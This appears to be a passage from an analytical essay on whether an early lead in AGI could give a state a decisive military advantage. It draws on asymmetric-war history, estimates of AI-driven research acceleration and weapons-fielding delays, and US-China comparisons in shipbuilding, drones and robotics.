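He attributes this to strategy. A direct strategy tries to destroy or resist the enemy's armed forces, while an indirect one tries to break the enemy's will. An indirect strategy means guerrilla war for the weak side and what he calls barbarism for the strong side, which includes systematic attacks on civilians and bombing that its leaders know has no military value. In the 2001 article, the strong side won 76 percent of wars in which both sides used the same type of strategy, but the weak side won 63 percent when the types differed.

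Vietnam is his main example. He calculates that in 1965 the United States and its allies were 53 times as strong as North Vietnam. American troops destroyed North Vietnamese units so regularly in pitched battles that the North changed its methods. Its soldiers learned to get so close to American units that the Americans could not call in air strikes or artillery without hitting their own men. Its leaders moved resources into the guerrilla war, and American bombing of the North between 1965 and 1968 did not persuade them to stop. The United States withdrew in 1973, and North Vietnam conquered the South in 1975.

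These numbers do not measure technology, though skeptics about military technology often find them useful. Arreguín-Toft treats technology as something that multiplies or divides power and leaves it out of his calculation. By his measure, China is now stronger than the United States because it has about four times the population and a larger army. He also counts stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the strong side, which lowers its share of victories.

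Strategy doesn't explain much of the decline either. The share of wars in which the two sides used different types of strategy rose from 5.9 percent in the first half of the nineteenth century to 22.2 percent in the second half of the twentieth. If the strong side had always won 76 percent of the wars in which both sides used the same type and 37 percent of the others, that change would have lowered its overall share of victories only from about 74 percent to 67 percent. The actual fall was almost 40 points, so something else must have changed. Arreguín-Toft discusses two likely causes, nationalism and the spread of modern weapons.

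The spread of weapons matters most here because it affects whether a technology gap would last. In *Arreguín-Toft, Ivan. How the Weak Win Wars*, a book review, Souva (2007) notes that arms makers in Britain, France, Germany and Austria once sold to countries around the world, including some on bad terms with the makers' own governments. He thinks weak states have probably gained from this even without an ally's help, which makes the effect hard to measure. Souva adds that states do not choose strategies at random, and that if geography, technology or the type of government determines the choice, it may also be the real cause of the war's outcome.

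Cianciara, in *How the Strong Lose Wars*, thinks the stronger side's aims matter more than its strategy. The stronger side tends to lose when it tries to transform the other country's political, economic or social system, and to win when its aims are narrower. In 1999, for example, NATO got Yugoslav troops out of Kosovo and left Yugoslavia's government in place. The difference between the two wars against Iraq also fits this pattern. The evidence is thin, because only seven wars between 1990 and 2008 met Cianciara's definition. The Allies also transformed Germany and Japan after 1945, though both countries had first suffered total defeat and the occupiers stayed for years. If Cianciara is right, a state with AGI would have a better chance of getting China to accept rules on AI than of making it democratic.

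Afghanistan shows how much a judgment about who won a war can depend on when it is made. In late 2001 the United States used air power, small teams of special forces and Afghan allies to bring down the Taliban government in about two months. The publisher's description of Arreguín-Toft's 2005 book lists this as a war that the United States won "in a few months". Arreguín-Toft himself left the war out of his figures for victories over time because it was too recent. The Taliban, who never had an air force that could challenge the American one, retook Kabul in August 2021, after almost 20 years of war and about 2,400 American military deaths.

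### Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020

A modest advantage in technology can still bring a large political gain. Armenia and Azerbaijan had disputed Nagorno-Karabakh, a mountainous region inside Azerbaijan with a mostly Armenian population, since the end of the Soviet Union. Armenian forces had held it and much of the surrounding land since 1994. Azerbaijan attacked on September 27, 2020, using Turkish armed drones and Israeli drones that fly into their targets. The Armenians' Soviet-era air defenses were ineffective against them, and videos of burning tanks persuaded many people that drones had won the war.

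After 44 days Armenia accepted a ceasefire that gave Azerbaijan the surrounding districts and part of the region itself. In September 2023 Azerbaijan took the rest in about a day, and nearly all of the roughly 100,000 Armenians who lived there fled.

Besides drones, Azerbaijan had over three times Armenia's population, years of oil revenue to spend on weapons, and strong Turkish support, while Russia, Armenia's ally, did not fight for Nagorno-Karabakh. Azerbaijani infantry still had to take the hilltop town of Shusha at close quarters. About 2,900 Azerbaijani soldiers died in 2020, against nearly 4,000 on the Armenian side. Azerbaijan's losses were too heavy to count as battlefield dominance, yet it got everything it wanted. It wanted land, and it never had to win the cooperation of the people living there because they left.

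### The war with Iran in 2026

The war between the United States and Iran is the most recent case and in some respects the most lopsided. The United States and Israel attacked on February 28, 2026, and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. According to SAN's *Big questions remain even as Pentagon declares ‘decisive’ victory in Iran*, the Pentagon claimed a "decisive military victory" at the ceasefire in early April, after 38 days of combat and 13,000 targets hit, or about 340 a day.

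Iran's military losses were heavy. The Indian Express' *What Trump achieved and failed to achieve in the Iran war*, which relays a Reuters analysis from about three months after the attack, gives the losses as 161 naval vessels and 82 percent of air defenses. Iran's air force was flying no missions. About a third of its missiles were gone, and another third were damaged or buried. The missile fractions are rough because nobody outside Iran knows how many it had. The same analysis puts the prewar total at 2,500 to 6,000 ballistic missiles, but AP's *Here’s where things stand after a tentative, 2-week Iran ceasefire took effect* (2026) cites an estimate of 8,000 to 10,000.

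In April, KIOS's *What has the U.S. war with Iran accomplished?* (2026) judged that President Trump had fallen well short of his larger aims of ending Iran's nuclear program and changing its regime. Mojtaba Khamenei, whom AP describes as close to the Revolutionary Guard and seen as even more hostile to the United States, succeeded his father. All of Iran's highly enriched uranium remained in the country, probably buried at sites that American aircraft had bombed in June 2025. The Indian Express reports that American intelligence agencies thought Iran could build a bomb in less than a year, the same estimate as before the war.

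Iran also gained leverage it had not been using before the attack. Even after losing most of its navy, it was able to close the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's traded oil passes, and it reportedly charged ships as much as $2 million each to get through.

The victory may also have used up more than half of the United States' prewar weapons stocks, according to an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. *What has the Iran war achieved?* (Ruthven, 2026) cites that analysis and mentions American news reports that Iran was rebuilding faster than expected.

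The fighting later resumed. Trump announced in May that a peace deal was imminent, but by July 8 another ceasefire was collapsing, according to Turse's *Another Trump Ceasefire With Iran Crumbles* (2026). On August 7, ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cited experts who thought Iran might still have enough uranium enriched to 60 percent to make up to 10 bombs after further processing.

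Better AI might have reduced the missile fire, or even reopened the strait, by choosing targets faster and finding hidden launchers. It would have made less difference to the uranium, because the attackers had a good idea where most of it was but needed either troops to dig it out or Iran's permission.

The war is also a partial test of Aschenbrenner's idea that drone swarms could win by threatening every enemy leader. Iran lost its supreme leader and many other senior officials, but the government kept functioning, and their replacements were no more willing to give in. A swarm that could reach every official, and each successor within hours, would be a much greater threat than the one Iran's leaders faced. The United States also did not send an army to occupy the country, so the war doesn't show what it could have achieved with all its strength.

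### Choosing the cases

| Case | Stronger side's advantage | How long it lasted | What it got | What else mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico, 1519–21 | Steel, horses, guns | Generations | Lasting rule | Native allies, smallpox |
| Peru, 1532–72 | Steel, horses, guns | Generations | Lasting rule, after 40 years | Civil war, plague, a captive emperor |
| Indian Ocean ports, 1506–13 | Somewhat better ships and cannons | Most of a century | Key ports, but not Aden | Local allies, limited aims |
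| Omdurman, 1898 | Machine guns, artillery, rifles | Decades | Rule until 1956 | Railway, a daylight attack |
| Nuclear monopoly, 1945–49 | Sole owner of the bomb | Four years | Few concessions | Small stockpile, large Soviet army |
| Vietnam, 1965–73 | Aircraft, firepower | Whole war | Withdrawal, then defeat of its ally | Guerrilla war, Soviet and Chinese aid |
| Afghanistan, 2001–21 | Nearly all equipment | Whole war | Quick victory, later reversed | Guerrilla war, refuge in Pakistan |
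| Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020 | Armed drones | Whole war | Most of the disputed land | Money, numbers, Turkish support |
| Iran, 2026 | Aircraft, missiles, intelligence | Still there in August 2026 | Great destruction, few political aims | Hormuz, no ground invasion |

Either side of the AGI debate could support its case by picking wars from this table. Those who expect a decisive advantage cite the defeat of the Aztecs and the Gulf War, while skeptics cite failed occupations. Counting every war, as Arreguín-Toft tries to do, avoids this problem but doesn't correct for the choices governments made before the fighting started.

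Lists of wars probably understate what a state with a very large advantage can obtain through threats, because a government that expects to lose quickly will often give in without fighting. In 1854 Japan opened two ports to American ships after Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steam-powered warships that Japan could not match. This was a clear case of a technology gap producing a political concession, but no dataset of wars includes it. The weak states that do fight often have some reason for hope, such as difficult terrain, a powerful ally or an impatient enemy. Strong states also usually avoid wars with opponents that could do them serious harm. The United States, for example, fought Iraq twice but never fought the Soviet Union directly.

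The gap between the two sides did not keep widening during any of these wars. Manco Inca's soldiers learned to use captured Spanish horses and weapons, and North Vietnam got anti-aircraft missiles from the Soviet Union. The American nuclear stockpile did grow from two bombs to 170, but this happened in peacetime, while the Soviet Union was closing the technology gap.

If a state's weapons improved ten times faster than usual, it would get 80 years of ordinary progress during an eight-year war, about the length of America's in Vietnam. Guerrillas who had learned to survive its first weapons would soon face very different ones. Robots could also make the stronger side more patient, because it would lose machines instead of soldiers. The Taliban took 20 years to outlast the United States, and might need much longer against an opponent that fought with robots. But that opponent would still need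 Afghans willing to run the country on its behalf.

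## How large a lead could be and how long it would last

None of those wars shows how far ahead AGI could put a country, because AI did not speed up weapons research in any of them. As a rough estimate, the technology gap equals the lead multiplied by the factor by which AI accelerates research. At a factor of 10, roughly the pace that Aschenbrenner imagines in *Situational Awareness*, a lead of one to three years would give a gap of 10 to 30 years, about what he claims for the Gulf War. A four-month lead at the same factor would give about 3.3 years. A two-year lead at a factor of 2 would give four years, which is short compared with the 30 years that air forces often keep a fighter in service.

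The formula overstates the leader's advantage because it assumes the rival makes no progress. A rival without AGI would still make a year of ordinary progress each year, so the gap is the lead multiplied by one less than the factor. At a factor of 10, this makes little difference, since a one-year lead produces a gap of nine years instead of ten. At a factor of 2, it halves the gap, so a two-year lead produces a gap of two years instead of four.

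The formula also uses one factor for the whole period, though the pace might keep rising or fall back. Most of the evidence about the factor comes from AI laboratories, where a researcher can test an idea by running a program, whereas a new missile needs materials, test flights and a production line. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI progress could soon accelerate dramatically. But they concede that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up other technology much, because experiments and supply chains for specialized materials take time.

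### The gap between the United States and China

Graylin, a technology executive who spent 35 years helping US companies build businesses in China, gives the shortest estimate of the American lead. His essay *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between the two countries' best models at two to three months, down from an earlier 12 to 14. He mentions "recent market data" but does not explain how the figure was calculated. A piece in The Cipher Brief gives the same figure, but it shares whole phrases with Graylin's essay, so the two should count as one estimate.

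Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found a longer lag. It combines many benchmarks into a single index and measures how long Chinese models take to match an American model's score. In January 2026 it reported that the lag had averaged seven months since 2023 and ranged from four to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and found that they trailed the best American models on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, the skills that matter most for automating AI research. Both measurements are older than Graylin's figure. He may be right that the gap has narrowed since, but he gives readers no way to check this.

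People often confuse this gap with the lag of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch put the open-weight lag at about three months in October 2025, and the UK's AI Security Institute put it at four to eight months that December. Epoch's estimate for open-weight models is shorter than its estimate for Chinese models, probably in part because Meta, an American company, released some of the best open-weight models of 2023 and 2024.

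The open-weight lag shows how soon a small state or a criminal group can get roughly what the leader had. Many of the strongest open-weight models now come from China, but the lag is a less reliable measure of how far behind China's best laboratory is, because that laboratory may have something better that it hasn't released. ByteDance, for example, keeps the model behind its popular Doubao chatbot closed.

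American companies hold models back too. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that outside researchers who examined Anthropic's data in the autumn of 2026 learned of three unreleased models, whose training had ended between July and October. A comparison of public models would leave these out and so understate the American lead, unless Chinese laboratories were holding back just as much.

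### How much AI has sped up AI research

The best evidence on the acceleration factor comes from Anthropic, and it has changed quickly. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. In a private version of the report, the company was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a true figure above two plausible. In September, the document Anthropic published with its Opus 5.5 model gave a speedup of at least 1.5, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* by the blogger thezvi.

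An outside assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), followed on November 5. A small team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times as fast. The team was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, the processing power used to build a model. It guessed, with much less confidence, that AI's help accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If the pace doubled and 80 percent of the extra progress came from AI, then AI alone would have made progress about 1.8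 times as fast.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. The benchmarks consist mostly of tasks with clear answers, so they may exaggerate progress on messier work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make 2026 look fast by comparison.

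Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepts that the cuts make the work harder to verify. He says publishing the causes of the speedup would have shown other developers how to go faster.

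Anthropic employees gave much higher figures in informal polls, where users of the newest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and making individuals faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR (2026) had already written in May, in a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

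The table applies the simple formula to several leads, using factors of 2 (close to the November estimate) and 10 (from Aschenbrenner's example). The last column gives the factor a side would need to get 20 years ahead.

| Lead | Gap at a factor of 2 | Gap at a factor of 10 | Factor needed for a 20-year gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 2.5 years | 80 |
| 7 months | 14 months | About 6 years | About 34 |
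| 1 year | 2 years | 10 years | 20 |
| 3 years | 6 years | 30 years | About 7 |

If the American lead is three to seven months and AI also doubles the pace of weapons research, the gap would be six to 14 months. Armies routinely fight with equipment much older than that. The estimate is probably too high anyway, since nobody has shown that AI has doubled the pace of weapons research.

### Whether the acceleration could feed itself

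A gap like the one in 1991 would therefore require a much higher factor, a much longer lead, or both. Those who expect a higher factor cite a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up the research again. But discoveries tend to get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, which works against the loop.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate how strong the loop would have to be. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up without any growth in the number of human researchers or the supply of training compute. Their condition multiplies three elasticities, each of which gives the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 percent change in another:

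- how much algorithms improve when research effort grows
- how much AI capabilities improve when algorithms do
- how much research effort grows when AI capabilities improve

If the product of the three elasticities is greater than one, the acceleration sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues use rough values of 1 for the first and 6.5 for the second, so the third must be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each one-point gain on Epoch's index would therefore have to make AI research about 15 percent more productive.

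Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient, so a company can train an equally good model with a third of the compute. If it uses the same compute as before, its new model will score about seven points higher. But tripling efficiency again in the same time will take about three times as much research effort, because the easier improvements are gone. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has made research about 9 percent more productive since coding agents appeared. At that rate, the new model would make research a little less than twice as productive, and progress would slow down unless the company also added people or chips. If each point made research 15 percent more productive, the new model would supply nearly all of the extra effort.

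They conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining in September 2026 but was getting stronger. This is compatible with the doubling at Anthropic, because AI can speed up research while a company's staff and chip supply are also growing. The two findings are not fully independent, since Cunningham works at METR.

Chan and colleagues look further ahead, to when AI does all the research. The group of 22 includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. Their analysis centers on *r*, which measures the returns to research effort. Once AI does all the work, progress fades if *r* is less than 1, continues at the same rate if it equals 1, and accelerates if it is greater. They cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would increase tenfold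 within about a year and a half.

Cunningham and colleagues set essentially the same quantity at 1, the border between steady progress and acceleration. A modest error in this number, which nobody can measure well, would therefore change the forecast completely.

Of the other possible obstacles, limited computing power is the most likely. AI researchers test their ideas by training models, so a million automated researchers would compete for the same chips. Chan and colleagues accept that, on the limited data available, software improvements alone could not cause an explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. An explosion remains possible if small experiments can show what will work at large scale. They call the evidence mixed and ask for more data. Training time could also slow progress, because some runs now take three months or more.

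Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the warning, has worked on these questions for several years at Forethought, a research organization. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), he and Tom Houlden gave about a 60 percent chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. They gave only about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years of progress into less than one. Both estimates assume that AI has already automated the research, and they rest partly on judgment.

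Davidson and co-authors have since extended the model to the whole economy in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* by adding a second loop, in which higher output pays for more research. This loop makes an explosion easier to reach, but may not make it fast. If the feedback is only just strong enough, many decades could pass before the effect on output became dramatic, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. Rivals would then have plenty of time to respond.

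The November report persuaded several forecasters that a period of fast AI progress is near. thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. His median date for an AI that could take over AI research moved from about 2030 to 2027. He and his colleagues now put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. He says the report was the biggest reason for the change, so these forecasts are largely based on the same evidence.

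An intelligence explosion might also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the abilities that help improve algorithms from the broader ones that matter to the economy. AI might improve quickly at tasks whose results a computer can check immediately, such as mathematics and much of programming, but slowly at everything else. Hacking, unlike designing a quieter submarine, is fairly close to the first kind, because an attack on a test system either works or fails. A state could therefore be decades ahead in cyberwar but only a year or two ahead in most other weapons. Chan and colleagues also use cyberspace as their example of where a state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one.

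### How a lead shrinks

The leader's success would help its rivals. Gwern argues in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* that once a country shows AGI is possible, others will race to build their own and will know more and more about how to do it. They can then borrow from the leader, imitate it or steal its work.

Laboratories can legally borrow methods that others publish, and Graylin says that Chinese companies usually release detailed papers with their major models. A follower can also learn from a leader through distillation, which means sending the leader's model a very large number of questions and training its own model on the answers. This saves much of the cost of working out what a good answer looks like. Graylin says that most or all laboratories do this to one another, but he doubts that it explains most of China's progress, given that about half of the world's AI researchers grew up and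 studied there.

Distillation works only if the follower can use the leader's model. A government that kept its best systems secret and used them only for research would prevent distillation, but it would also give up the revenue that helps pay for the next system.

A rival could still steal a secret model. Aschenbrenner predicts in *Situational Awareness* that better algorithms might soon give the United States as much of an advantage as a computing cluster ten or even 100 times larger. Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from about threefold to tenfold a year, so a tenfold advantage represents one to two years of work. A spy who copied the key ideas could wipe out most of that advantage. Stealing a finished model would be even faster, and Aschenbrenner thinks that China could then have the stolen AI improve itself. If China took fewer precautions than the United States, it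 might reach superintelligence first.

Graylin thinks any advantage in software is temporary, because know-how is much harder to secure than nuclear material. He mentions reports that unauthorized people gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model and that the company accidentally released the source code of one of its products. These cases show that secrets leak, though neither shows that a foreign government obtained a frontier model.

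### What could keep a gap open

A country that stole an AI model would still need chips to run it. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches human experts at research, one leading company's present stock of chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. If China stole the same model but had a tenth of the chips, it could run only a tenth as many. The world's stock of AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a country with a tenth of its rival's chips would need about two years to reach the rival's present level.

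In 2024, Aschenbrenner thought that China could overcome this disadvantage. He estimated that Huawei's chips gave only two to three times less performance per dollar than Nvidia's, and he expected electricity to limit the largest clusters more than chips would. Graylin argues that American export controls have not preserved the lead, because the gap between models narrowed while the controls were tightening. But the gap might have narrowed even faster without them. Graylin also puts China's domestic alternatives one to two generations behind the most advanced Western technology, which suggests that the controls still hinder China.

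Weapons may be harder to copy than the AI that helps to design them. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli's *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) argues that advanced weapons in general have become harder to copy. Before the First World War, Germany had its own version of HMS Dreadnought, Britain's revolutionary battleship, about three years after the original. China's J-20 stealth fighter entered service in 2017, about 12 years after the American F-22, and Gilli and Gilli judged it still inferior despite years of Chinese espionage.

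Their explanation is that weapons have become far more complex. So many parts of a stealth fighter affect one another that plans and stolen files are not enough to build one. Engineers also need practical knowledge from making and repairing similar machines, and much of that knowledge is never written down. A country without this experience may have to repeat much of the original work.

On this view, a short lead in AI could produce a longer lead in weapons, because a rival might copy the leader's AI in a day and still need years to make the leader's engines. But the leader would also need practical experience to build weapons that nobody had made before, and an AGI with the skills of good engineers would probably help a follower work out what the stolen files left out. The argument also applies better to stealth aircraft than to cheap drones, which armies in Ukraine have copied and countered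 within months.

Compounding could also widen a gap. As long as the pace keeps rising, the leader enters each faster stage before its rival does, so the technology gap grows even if the lead in calendar time stays the same. When the pace drops, the gap shrinks. Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that AI progress will come in "growth spurts", because AI will be better at improving some parts of a system than others. For example, if software already uses chips at half their maximum efficiency, research can at most double its speed. Progress then depends on the parts that AI has not learned to improve.

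Suppose that two countries begin with equal weapons and that one gets AGI a year before the other. In each country, AGI speeds up weapons research to twice the ordinary rate in the first year and ten times in the second, and then some bottleneck brings it back down to twice. The leader is one year of ordinary progress ahead after its first year with AGI and nine years ahead after its second. In the third year the rival's research runs at ten times the ordinary rate, and the gap falls back to one year. The large lead grows and nearly disappears within two years, and the leader would have to build and use its new weapons in that time.

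Gwern asks people who favor a race what the winner would do with its lead. The options in the essay include hacking on a huge scale to cripple China's AI programs, air strikes on the Chinese mainland, sharing the technology with Beijing, and enjoying a year of rapid growth until Chinese AGIs arrive. Gwern suspects that governments would choose some easier stopgap. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to bomb the Soviet Union before it could build up its own arsenal. Gwern thinks this could, at least in theory, have preserved the American nuclear monopoly, but that it was never going to happen.

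## How fast AI becomes military power

A lead in research gives a country better designs, but its units have to fight with the equipment they already have. Fielding means turning a working technology into equipped, trained and supplied forces. If AI made research ten times faster but fielding stayed as slow as it is now, a country could have designs decades ahead of its rival's and still go to war with much the same weapons.

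Militaries can field new technology fastest when it is software for equipment they already have. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened a website where about three million of its staff could use a commercial chatbot. A drone can receive new guidance software overnight, while a new missile or submarine takes years to field.

### From a design to a trained unit

A new weapon has to get through design, testing and production. People then have to learn to operate it and work out how to fight with it. AI would probably help most with design, since engineers already do much of that work on computers. Testing depends more on physical trials, such as running an engine for hundreds of hours or flying a missile.

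The best public figures on delay come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's major weapon programs now take just over 12 years on average to reach initial operational capability, when some units have the system and can operate and maintain it. The 43 programs that have reached this point took about 11 years, and another 17 are expected to take more than 12. These figures may be optimistic, because the average leaves out six programs that have not set a new date, and other programs have postponed earlier milestones without moving their final deadline.

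If AGI arrived in 2030 and the Pentagon started an average weapons program that year, the first units would get the weapon in 2042. For a lead of one to three years to be decisive, as Aschenbrenner expects, the Pentagon would also have to field weapons several times faster.

The Pentagon already has a faster route for programs that should finish within five years. But between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programs that took it started with immature technologies, and GAO found that this delayed them. A country with AGI might have the same problem constantly, because its AI scientists would keep producing inventions that nobody had yet turned into reliable equipment.

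Capable AI could reduce some of these delays. The Navy cut its Constellation frigate program from 20 ships to two after years of trouble with an unstable design. The Air Force's acquisition chief recommended canceling a control system for GPS satellites after more than 13 years of development and $7 billion. Better engineers would presumably have helped both programs. GAO also blames a process that finalizes a weapon's requirements years before anyone builds it, and officials would have to change that process themselves.

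Simulation could replace some physical tests, but engineers would need accurate digital models. One such model is a digital twin, a virtual copy that updates with data from the real system. GAO found that few programs had a digital twin that fully met its standards.

Soldiers can also reject new equipment. GAO's *Beyond Business as Usual* (2026) cites the Army's augmented-reality headset as an example of waste in buying weapons. Soldiers who tested early versions complained of headaches and nausea, which more computing power would not have fixed.

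The 12-year average describes the most expensive and complicated weapons, and cheap equipment can reach troops much faster. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) reports a Pentagon announcement that one office had delivered more than 25,000 systems to American forces in the Middle East that year, for about $782 million. More than 24,000 of them were defenses against drones. Just over 1,300 were attack drones, so the delivery is better evidence of fast buying than of mass production.

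### Ships, drones and robots

A working design still has to be built in large numbers, and the United States starts far behind China in several kinds of manufacturing.

The difference is greatest in ships. Funaiole's July 2026 testimony to a House subcommittee, *Charting a New Course*, puts China's share of global shipbuilding output at more than 53 percent in 2025, up from less than 5 percent in 2000. The American share was 0.11 percent in 2024 and effectively zero in 2025. Asia News Network's *China retains spot as largest shipbuilder* (2026) gives China 56.1 percent for 2025, measured by the weight the ships can carry. The number of active commercial shipyards in the United States has fallen by more than 70 percent since 1975, according to the OECD (2026).

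These figures are for merchant ships. The United States still builds warships, including nuclear submarines, and Funaiole says its navy keeps important technological advantages. But China's largest shipbuilder makes tankers, container ships, destroyers and submarines, often in the same yards and with the same docks and steel. The Chinese navy already has more battle force ships than the American navy, and is projected to have about 425 by 2030. Funaiole concedes that building merchant ships and warships together may make a yard less efficient. But in a long war, having such yards would help China repair damaged ships and replace lost ones.

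Ukraine and Russia are far ahead of the United States in making small attack drones. Reuters' *Pentagon says US industry still years from matching Ukraine's wartime output* (2026) projects that Ukraine will make six to seven million of them in 2026, while the Pentagon's main program will have ordered just under 200,000 by February 2027. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *America should work fast and establish drone dominance*, cites Ukrainian military intelligence as saying that Russia plans in 2026 to make 7.3 million first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera. Price explains part of the gap. Warrior Maven reports that Ukraine pays about $500 to $1,000 for a drone and the United States $10,000 or more.

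China's military drone output is harder to establish. Warrior Maven puts Chinese companies' share of the global drone market at almost 90 percent. Most of those sales are civilian, but the factories would be available for military production in a war.

Better guidance can make up for smaller numbers only to a point. An army with 200,000 drones that hit 80 percent of the time would get 160,000 hits, while an army with six million drones that hit 20 percent of the time would get 1.2 million.

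Annual installations of industrial robots are a rough measure of how quickly a country can automate its factories. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, China installed 354,000 robots in 2025, 59 percent of the world total. The United States installed almost 38,500. Chinese companies made more than half of China's new robots, so an embargo would slow the country down less than it would have a decade ago.

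### Why some armed forces adopt faster

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Horowitz argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on both its financial cost and how much a force must change its structure, careers and habits to adopt it. He calls this adoption-capacity theory. The financial cost is lower when each unit is cheap or civilian industry already makes something similar. Horowitz expects organizational change to be easier for a force that defines its mission broadly, experiments a lot and has not had decades to settle into its ways.

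Rich, established powers tend to benefit from expensive innovations that fit existing habits, but they may fail to use an innovation well if it requires deep reorganization, even when they can afford it.

The aircraft carrier is one of his cases. At the end of the First World War, only the Royal Navy had a working carrier. The Japanese and American navies got their first in 1922. But Britain had given control of its naval aircraft to the new Royal Air Force in 1918, and the navy did not fully get it back until 1939. Many British admirals saw aircraft mainly as scouts and support for battleships. The Japanese and Americans built larger air groups and practiced using them as the main striking force. In December 1941 Japan attacked Pearl Harbor with six carriers and more than 350 aircraft, an operation Britain could not have matched.

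Britain had fallen behind after an early lead of about four years. Organization was one reason, but Britain also had less money than before the war and needed ships for the Atlantic. Its carriers could still be effective. In November 1940, 21 biplanes from one carrier crippled three Italian battleships at Taranto.

By Horowitz's standards, AI software should be cheap to adopt, because civilian companies pay for most of its development and another copy costs little. The organizational changes could be very difficult, however, if getting the full benefit means letting machines do work that now gives officers their rank and purpose. A force might then have excellent AI but use it mainly for routine tasks such as writing reports.

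Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes a related argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). His diffusion theory says that the country that spreads a general-purpose technology through the most industries gains more in the long run than the one that makes the first breakthroughs. Many other accounts of economic rivalry focus on which country dominates the newest industry. Spreading the technology takes decades and depends on what Ding calls skill infrastructure, meaning the schools, professional bodies and links between universities and industry that produce many competent engineers.

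Ding's examples include the late nineteenth century. Germany dominated synthetic dyes, the most scientific new industry, and Europe was ahead of the United States in much of basic science. But American manufacturers used machine tools and interchangeable parts in one industry after another, from guns and sewing machines to bicycles and cars, and American colleges trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. By the First World War, the United States had overtaken Britain in productivity and become the largest industrial power. In a 2023 article, Ding and Allan Dafoe apply the same reasoning to armed forces, using electricity as their main case. They expect AI to change militaries over a long period and to favor those that can draw on a strong civilian industry.

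Horowitz and Ding disagree somewhat about who would benefit. Horowitz worries that China would adopt AI faster than the US government. Ding has argued that people overrate China because it is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it. His evidence concerns the civilian economy, including the weaker links between Chinese universities and companies. The robot figures are evidence against his view, at least in manufacturing, where China is spreading automation faster than any other country.

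AGI could also weaken the mechanism behind Ding's theory. If countries fall behind because they lack competent engineers, a system that can do an engineer's work would remove the shortage, and could do so quickly wherever there were enough chips. Horowitz's theory is less vulnerable because generals would still have to accept a new command structure, even an excellent one designed by AGI.

### How a slow adopter loses its lead

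These delays can cancel a lead in AI. In a simple example, country A reaches an AI capability in 2030 and country B reaches it in 2032. Each immediately uses it to start developing the same weapon. A takes seven years to put the weapon in the hands of trained units, and B takes four. B fields it in 2036 and A in 2037, because the three extra years A takes exceed its two-year lead in AI.

AI could also shorten the fielding times. Suppose design takes two of A's seven years and one of B's four, and AI makes design almost instantaneous. Or suppose, more ambitiously, that AI halves the time every stage takes.

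| Case | A's fielding time | A has the weapon | B's fielding time | B has the weapon | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 7 years | 2037 | 4 years | 2036 | B, by a year |
| AI removes design time | 5 years | 2035 | 3 years | 2035 | Neither |
| AI halves every stage | 3.5 years | Mid-2033 | 2 years | 2034 | A, by six months |

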